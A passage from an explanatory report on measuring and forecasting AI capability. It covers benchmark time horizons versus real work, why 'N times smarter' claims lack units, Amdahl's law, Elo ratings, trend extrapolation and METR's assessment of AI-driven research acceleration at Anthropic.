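The October value at 80% matches Naam's, and the slow growth of the 80% horizon fits his claim that it has lagged behind the forecasts at OpenAI. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's horizons have doubled every three to four months in recent years, so growth inside OpenAI at the 50% level was slower, but not dramatically. These figures are approximate because each curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Changes in what researchers delegate could account for some of the growth.

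METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, but in this estimate they don't. One possible reason is that agents fail at short tasks because of vague requests or faulty tools, which a more capable model doesn't fix.

The ratio of 33 also sounds larger than the difference in success rates, though that difference is still big for anyone who relies on the agents. On the October curve, OpenAI's agents would complete about 29% of nine-hour tasks, while the benchmark-based estimate is about 80%.

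Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided at work, and the merge study, which used a different method, supports this. The factor of 33 is much less certain because it combines differences in ability with differences in how people time, choose and describe tasks. It also applies only at 80% success. A manager could learn more from agents' success rates on her own team's tasks than from dividing METR's horizons by 33.

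### More code and longer reviews

Even if AI makes each person faster, the organisation's output may not rise by as much. Suppose a team writes ten code changes a week and has time to review twelve. If AI doubles the number written to twenty, the team can release only twelve, a rise of 20%, and the other eight wait for review.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Across 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, the gains for individuals persisted until May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Without a randomised comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because teams that adopted AI heavily may also have been taking on more ambitious projects.

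OpenAI's records show a similar contrast between activity and results. By October, its researchers' agents were running for a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. The Rundown AI notes that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the agents' work. OpenAI's internal index of model capabilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, though it combines different benchmarks from OpenAI's. Any speedup may also take time to appear in the index, because models that benefit from the latest agents are still in development.

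Computing power may be one bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers have been running more experiments each, but the company's computing power has grown too. OpenAI expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. Separately, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Some signs suggest that AI also helps in practice. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These declines are better evidence than the amount of code, since people stopped asking for help they used to need.

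Checking AI's work can take up part of the time it saves. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Many of the results came with formal proofs that a computer can check. Most office work has no such proofs, so a person has to find the mistakes.

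## Does it make sense to say that a machine is so many times more capable than a person?

Naam's factor of 33 compares two lengths of time, so readers can work out what it means and argue about whether it is right. Well-known predictions about AI often also give one number for how many times more capable, intelligent or powerful than people a machine will be. Readers can't judge such a *capability multiplier* without knowing what quantity it multiplies.

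### Published multipliers

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has made the largest of these claims. On his website, he predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which summarises the relevant passage of his book, he bases this figure on the total computing capacity that people produce in a year. Kurzweil is therefore comparing a year's output of computers with everyone alive, rather than one machine with one person.

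The figure fits his forecasts for hardware. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that in 25 years computers would be a billion times more powerful and 100,000 times smaller, which means power would double every ten months. Computing power has a true zero, so "a billion times" is a meaningful ratio once someone has settled how much computing a brain does. But more computing doesn't bring the same multiple of ability. For example, a program might play a game with 30 legal moves in every position by examining all possible sequences of moves. With a billion times the computing power, it could look about six moves further ahead. That might make it much stronger, but few people would call it a billion times better at the game. AI Impacts notes that elsewhere Kurzweil seems to agree that software also has to improve substantially.

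According to the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". This number differs from the earlier one, but the two predictions don't contradict each other because this one is about people connected to machines.

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, predicted that within three decades a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average person (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). Psychologists set the average IQ at 100, so the computer would score 100,000. But they could just as well have set the average at 0, and then a score 1,000 times the average would also be 0, the same as the average person's.

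By 2024 Son had stopped mentioning IQ and raised the number. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a message to shareholders, Son (2024) predicted an AI "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" in about ten years, but gave no unit. He suggested that such an AI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. That reduction could be measured, but there is no reason accidents should fall in proportion to a driver's intelligence. In his message for 2026, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) gave no multiplier and wrote only that AI will "far surpass human intelligence".

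In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He uses the number for emphasis, since his argument would be the same with 100 or 10,000.

Other multipliers are rates of growth. *Monday's Musings*, from the technology consultancy Constellation Research, proposes a "Ray's Law" by which AI capabilities double every seven months, and forecasts a 1,500% increase in two years. But doubling every seven months gives an increase of about 980% in two years, and 1,500% requires doubling every six months. The seven-month rate may come from METR's first chart of time horizons, which had the same doubling time. If so, the quantity that doubles is the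 length of certain software tasks.

### Ratios and changes of scale

Suppose a machine scores 30 on a test and a person scores 10. Whether the machine is "three times as good" depends on the kind of scale the test uses, because each kind allows the scores to be changed in different ways without altering what they mean.

| Scale | An allowed change | Machine | Person | Machine ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
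| Ratio | Multiply every score by 60 | 1,800 | 600 | 3 |
| Interval | Add 100 to every score | 130 | 110 | 1.18 |
| Ordinal | Square every score | 900 | 100 | 9 |

A ratio between two scores is meaningful only if it stays the same under every allowed change of scale. On a ratio scale it does, because the only allowed change is to multiply both scores by the same factor, as when converting hours to minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index is at best an interval scale, whose zero point is arbitrary, so it cannot show how many times more capable a machine is than a person. Scores on C-test ONE, which are measured in bits, may form a ratio scale, but no person has taken that test.

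A proper ratio scale isn't enough either, according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. To support a claim about capability, a number has to measure something accurately, and that thing has to be what people care about. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and speed is what sprinting is about. Speed also helps a footballer, but a player who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good at football. Both conditions can be met roughly if one only wants to know who is better, but a ratio requires both to be met almost exactly.

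Time horizons illustrate the problem. The essay puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. The advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would likewise have been about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

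The same results look far less dramatic as plain test scores. Each time the horizon doubles, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by about six percentage points. People could therefore describe the same improvement as a doubling of capability or as a gain of about six points.

The essay suggests that, in general, the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult recalls 7 × 8 much faster than a child who hasn't memorised it can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a mathematics doctoral student can answer far faster. If time does grow exponentially with difficulty, a machine that improves at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

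Capability may really have grown exponentially without our intuitions registering it. Eyes and ears compress large differences in brightness and loudness, and we may do the same with differences in ability. The essay accepts this as possible, but if so, people also differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. A machine could then be 100 times better than the average person at physics and still be nowhere near the best physicists. "A hundred times better than a human" would no longer imply "better than every human", which is how most people would understand it.

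### Averaging over tasks

A multiplier for overall capability has to combine many tasks, and the result can depend on whether the machine's speed is divided by the person's or the reverse. Suppose a machine is ten times faster than a person at one task and ten times slower at another. Averaging the machine's speed relative to the person's makes the machine seem about five times faster overall, but averaging the inverse ratios makes the person seem about five times faster.

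| | Person | Machine | Person's time ÷ machine's | Machine's time ÷ person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 | 0.1 |
| Booking a venue | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 0.1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | | | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a machine is ten times faster than a person at one task and ten times slower at another. The arithmetic mean of the machine-to-person speed ratios, 10 and 0.1, is about 5, which suggests that the machine is five times faster, but averaging the person-to-machine ratios also gives about 5, which suggests that it is five times slower. The results conflict because a ratio of 10 raises the arithmetic mean far more than a ratio of 0.1 lowers it. The geometric mean treats a tenfold advantage and a tenfold disadvantage as equal and opposite, so it gives √(10 × 0.1) = 1 in both directions.

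The geometric mean is consistent, but it doesn't measure how long a day's work takes. For one summary and one booking, the person takes 20 minutes and the machine takes 101, so the machine is about five times slower. For 99 summaries and one booking, the person takes 1,000 minutes and the machine takes 199, so the machine is about five times faster. An employer can get a meaningful multiplier by adding up the times for a stated mix of work and dividing the person's total by the machine's.

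An employer can also divide the work. If the machine writes the summary and the person books the venue, the two tasks take 11 minutes of work in total, little more than half what the person needs alone.

No average speedup is meaningful if the machine cannot do some of the tasks at all. If it does half of them a thousand times faster than a person but never finishes the rest, it makes no sense to call it "500 times faster" overall.

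### Bottlenecks

Even on a single job, the machine may speed up only part of the work. Suppose it does 90% of a job a hundred times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the machine speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that part. Here this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. For a job that used to take a 40-hour week, it gives:

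| Speed-up of the 90% | Time for the whole job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 hours 36 minutes | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 4 hours 22 minutes | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 4 hours 2 minutes | 9.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 4 hours | 10 times |

Going from a hundredfold to a millionfold speed-up saves only another 22 minutes, because at a hundredfold the four hours that the machine can't shorten already make up most of the time the job takes.

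Wang himself points to such bottlenecks when he writes that models are now held back by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and no longer by intelligence. If experiments take 30% of the time in a research project and cannot go any faster, a machine that does everything else a thousand times faster will speed up the project by a factor of 3.3.

Wang nevertheless expects AI to accelerate nearly every field beyond what people can follow. He could be right, since the formula assumes that the job is still done the same way. A laboratory with very fast thinkers might choose better experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations, which would each shorten the 30%. The formula therefore gives a reliable limit when a company adds AI to an unchanged process, but only a weak one if it rebuilds the process around AI.

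### What a chess rating measures

Chess has a long-established scale for comparing people and machines, the *Elo rating*. The expected score of player A against player B, where a draw counts as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The formula uses only the difference between them:

| Lead in rating points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
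| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Having twice another player's rating doesn't correspond to any fixed advantage. A player rated 2,800 is favored over one rated 1,400 by odds of about 3,200 to 1, but a player rated 800 is favored over one rated 400 by only 10 to 1.

One can convert a rating R into a *strength*, 10^(R/400), which, unlike R, has a true zero. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains that a player of zero strength would always lose, and that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, so "twice as strong" has a definite meaning in terms of odds.

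The odds of winning depend on the game as well as the players. A player who wins 60% of games against a rival, with no draws, will win 71% of first-to-four matches. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, although neither player has become more skilful. The same advantage in skill gives smaller odds in backgammon than in chess, because backgammon involves more luck.

The best chess programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played. Their odds of winning are therefore too large to measure, but it seems strange to call them infinitely better at chess. They find moves that no person would, but the essay argues that they win mainly because a player has to make a clear mistake to lose a high-level game, and the programs don't make any. When two programs play each other from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw, so tournament organisers have to use unbalanced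 positions to find out which is better. The apparent gap between two programs thus depends partly on the positions the organisers choose.

Saying that a person has practically no chance of beating a top chess program is more informative than giving a multiplier. Multipliers are even less informative for activities that are not contests. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming competitions, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, but the winner may be only slightly better each time. The size of those odds matters little to a customer who needs a working program.

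### Multipliers that do mean something

All these objections apply to ratios of intelligence or overall capability. Time, cost and output each have a clear unit and a true zero, and their ratios support a fair comparison if the work is of equal quality. People who talk about a "10x engineer", for example, usually mean someone who gets about ten times as much done, and make no claim about the engineer's intelligence.

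Some of the results described earlier can be stated as multiples. In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, the AI was three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money, and that ratio is the same in pence or dollars.

Holding quality fixed can greatly change a ratio. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that using GPT-5 cut costs by a factor of 474, but by a factor of only 1.18 when they included the cost of checking and rework. The smaller figure is the better guide for an employer who needs work of the same standard.

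A ratio can also be a count of copies. If a company can run 1,000 copies of a model that each do as much as one employee, it has the output of 1,000 employees, as long as the work splits into separate pieces. But more copies don't always make up for lower quality. For example, 1,000 average physicists working in 1915 might not have produced the general theory of relativity.

Money is perhaps the least bad unit for a broad comparison. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, though not how much more capable the model is. But prices also depend on competition and on how many buyers have learned to use the product, so revenue can double while the models stay the same.

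Arguments about superintelligence often don't need a multiplier. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It accepts that greater intelligence may not always bring more power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But it argues that the gap between people and chimpanzees is obvious even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

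This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that the idea of superintelligence depends on a single scale. A machine that was better than people at everything that matters for gaining control would be ahead however we weighted those abilities, just as GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. But the comparison with chimpanzees shows only that such gaps are possible. To predict how soon one might open between AI and people, we would need to estimate rates of progress, which we can't get from a ranking alone.

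People can often judge the rough size of a gap without a unit. Most would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. Such judgements are enough for many arguments, but only where people broadly agree. People don't agree on how large the differences in intelligence between humans are compared with those between species.

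### Graphs of intelligence and the width of the human range

Some popular graphs put a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Albert Einstein on one axis of intelligence, with AI as a line that rises past each of them. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2017), discusses a dispute about how far apart these points should be. Yudkowsky argues that people imagine the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein to be about as large as the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, but that it is tiny by any objective measure. On this view, if AI took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, it might then pass from ordinary person to Einstein in a day.

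The researcher Katja Grace drew the opposite conclusion from the history of game-playing programs. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo. In 1997 the best Go program needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

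Alexander considers several explanations for the wide human range. Grace suggests that harmful mutations keep people's abilities far apart. Breaking a random part of a machine can easily make it worse, so the variation among people is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better brain. Another explanation is that the human brain evolved for other purposes and plays chess very inefficiently, so beginners may play almost as badly as possible. A third is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average performance stays within the human range for a long time.

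Brain measurements don't settle how far apart the animals should be on a scale of intelligence. The *encephalisation quotient*, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (a factor of 5 compared with 3), but smaller as a difference (2 units compared with 5). Nobody has a theory of how intelligence depends on this quotient, which we would need to choose between the two comparisons.

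How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast AI is improving, so chess is not a general guide. Between March and September 2026, AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to above the estimated score of the average human tester. Chess programs, by contrast, improved over decades, on much slower computers and with far less funding.

A different objection is that people and AI don't belong on the same axis. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, an online post, gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. No person has this mix of abilities, so the model has no single place on a human scale.

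Several readers defended the graphs. One pointed out that language models process text in tokens rather than words, so the task is like asking a person to talk until they have used 269 words beginning with T. Another tried the task on OpenAI's o3, which managed it easily. A third expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years, in which case the graph would be roughly right. The post's author doubted that progress would be so even, since by extrapolation AI would soon be superhuman at advanced mathematics but only moderately good at ordering a pizza.

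The example is out of date, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A graph with one axis puts machines and people in the right order when the machine is worse than people at everything or better at everything, because the order is then the same however the tasks are weighted. Between those two stages, AI doesn't reach the human level at any single moment, and the moment a graph shows depends on the tasks its maker had in mind. The distance between the line for AI and the mark for Einstein has no definite meaning at any stage, so nobody can read a multiplier from it.

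### How to state a defensible multiplier

Anyone who wants to say that a machine is N times better than a person at something should give:

1. the quantity and its unit, which needs a true zero, such as minutes, dollars or finished reports;
2. the tasks and the proportions in which they occur, with totals for that mix in place of an average of ratios;
3. the people, including their experience and the tools they used;
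4. the machine, including the model, the harness, the number of attempts and the budget;
5. the standard of quality that both sides had to meet;
6. whether the figure includes checking, corrections and the parts of the job that the machine cannot speed up;
7. the margin of error, and whether the figure is a measurement or a forecast.

An invented statement that meets these conditions might read: "Our six bookkeepers, each with at least five years' experience, took 27 hours to process a normal week's 80 invoices and 5 disputed payments by hand. With [model name] in our usual accounting software, one attempt per item and a budget of $20, they took 9 hours, including all checks and corrections, and made no more errors. Over 20 weeks of measurement, the 95% range for the speed-up was 2.6 to 3.5." The firm could fairly say that its bookkeepers work three times as fast with the model, but not that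 the model is three times as capable as a bookkeeper, because it never measured what the model could do alone.

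## How are forecasts of capability growth made?

Forecasters can extend a measured trend in AI capability or model the causes of progress. Many forecasts of both kinds use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast assumes that a quantity will keep doubling at its past pace. If a time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

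H = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The table extends this horizon using three doubling times from METR's data: 7 months since 2019, about 4 months since 2023, and 3.6 months since 2024 on the original suite.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 121 hours | 1,220 hours |
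| 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours | 129 hours |

After one year, the forecasts range from one working week to three. After two years, they range from about three weeks to seven months.

The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. After a year, 5 hours grows to 16 at the slowest rate, and 66 hours grows to 665 at the fastest. Most of that 40-fold spread comes from the starting value, and the choice of doubling time matters as much only after more than two years.

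### The start date and the choice of models

A fitted trend line averages the rate of progress over the whole period it covers. If progress sped up in 2024 and the faster pace continues, a line fitted to data from 2019 onward will underestimate future capability. A line that starts in 2024 follows recent progress more closely, but it rests on fewer models, so one lucky result can change its slope. For example, METR first saw signs of a faster trend in data from only six models.

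*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, takes the recent doubling time as 3.5 months but expects it to be temporary. It suggests that developers gained a lot by expanding reinforcement learning, which had previously used little computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power, developers can't keep expanding it as fast. Even so, two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace would.

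Readers of the post noticed that growth in the 80% horizons seemed to have slowed again after OpenAI's o3, while growth in the 50% horizons had not. METR later corrected its fitting program, which narrowed that difference.

The forecaster also has to decide which models to include, such as every major release or only those that beat all earlier ones. A change in the mix of companies can make a combined trend speed up even if no company's own growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

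### Converting one measure into another

METR's suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so forecasters sometimes estimate them from ECI scores. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI. At Epoch AI's recent figure of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months.

Any error in the rule grows with the distance from the last measured model. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of four hours and a later one scores higher on the ECI:

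| Points per doubling | Horizon at +5 points | Horizon at +15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 hours | 54 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 6 | 7.1 hours | 23 hours |

The three versions give similar estimates at five points, but at 15 points the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. Researchers can check the rule within the measured range, using models that have both a benchmark score and a measured horizon. Beyond that range, they have to assume that whatever raises benchmark scores keeps lengthening horizons at the same rate. That assumption could fail if, for example, developers improved models' short answers faster than their work on long projects.

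The scores also contain errors. If a model's ECI is three points too high, the rule overestimates its horizon by about 50%. Such errors may explain part of the gap Naam finds between benchmarks and real work.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

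Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Epoch AI used logarithms for time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means steady doubling. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

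WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Other abilities may have improved more slowly.

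### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second claim of acceleration concerns Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster.

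The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

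The result depends on choices like those described above. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its competitors, in which case its acceleration overstates that of the field. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional.

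Toby Ord offers another reading, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in capability. Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 after allowing for this jump.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Anthropic had fitted a line to its leading models up to Opus 4.6 that rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Growth at 1.9 times that pace would add about 26 points in a year. If 5.8 of those points were a one-off gain, the remaining 20 would be about 1.5 times the earlier rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests that the jump may have been temporary, and that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to those Epoch AI runs.

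Later results are evidence against the idea that progress jumped and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model estimated an acceleration of 1.7, and adding newer, unreleased models raised this to 1.9. If progress had returned to normal after Mythos, the new models should have lowered the estimate. The later results don't rule out Ord's figure, which still implies that progress has sped up.

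The exact number also matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

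### A doubled rate is not a doubled capability

Suppose the best model scores 150 on the ECI and the top score rises by 14 points a year. A year later, the best model scores 164. If the rate were twice as high, it would score 178. The gain would be twice as large, but that wouldn't make the model scoring 178 twice as capable as the one scoring 164, because the zero of the ECI is arbitrary.

Under Naam's rule, a gain of 14 points multiplies the time horizon by about 7, and a gain of 28 points multiplies it by nearly 50. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points, or twice as many doublings of the time horizon, in the same time. A company that makes two years of progress in one reaches the level it was expected to reach a year later. How much more work its models can do depends on how those points translate into practical ability.

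### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic told METR that AI still mostly assists researchers and does little entirely by itself. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

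Staff estimate much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they were without AI. Infobae reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company.

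The wording of the question matters too. In a May 2026 survey, respondents thought AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold (METR, 2026). Counting output can also overstate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls an eightfold figure for lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the increase in productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes how much of this is due to AI. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. If AI lets them try more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing those ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

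software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI. Doubling the pace through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research computing grows by the same factor as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that 55% to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives AI's labour a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

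The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training doesn't rule this out, because a company can spend more on experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. But the effects of spending and AI are hard to separate. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters for forecasts because a speed-up that depends on buying ever more computing power can continue only while the company can pay for it.

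### Milestones and curves that bend upwards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model this feedback directly. The first milestone in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. Later milestones are an AI that surpasses the best human researchers and then superintelligence, which far exceeds people at every intellectual task. The forecasters estimate when the first milestone will arrive, then use their estimate of how much such an AI would speed up research to work out how soon the next milestone would follow.

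To date the superhuman coder, one of their methods extended METR's time horizons. Some of its simulations used steady doubling, while others used a faster-than-exponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The total for any number of doublings stays below 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months:

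| Number of doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | 160 months | 39 months |

The forecasters' main argument for this curve was that an AI able to do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. They also thought that later doublings might be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one.

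In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a detailed critique. He argued that the curve had little support in theory, fitted the past data badly, and largely fixed the answer in advance. Readers can check the last point using the table. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the accelerating curve gets there in about 26 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 43,000 times shorter, it takes 37 months. Under steady doubling, the same change in starting point would add more than five years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

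The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but they defended the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. Their argument about infinite horizons correctly shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Epoch AI's tests don't settle this either, because curves that predict quite different futures fitted the data about equally well.

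The project's later model, from December 2025, relates time horizons to *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency. It then simulates how automated coding and better research judgement increase those gains. This makes the feedback explicit but adds quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much good judgement contributes compared with more experiments. In November 2026, Naam still counted the group's latest updates among the forecasts that a singularity will happen fairly soon.

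### Cotra and Naam on feedback

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the Anthropic assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra's argument starts from effective compute. If better software and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units without faster growth in training compute requires three units from software, three times as much as before. If software instead contributes two units out of three, it has to contribute five out of six to double the total, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra arrives at a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for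 uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's best guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

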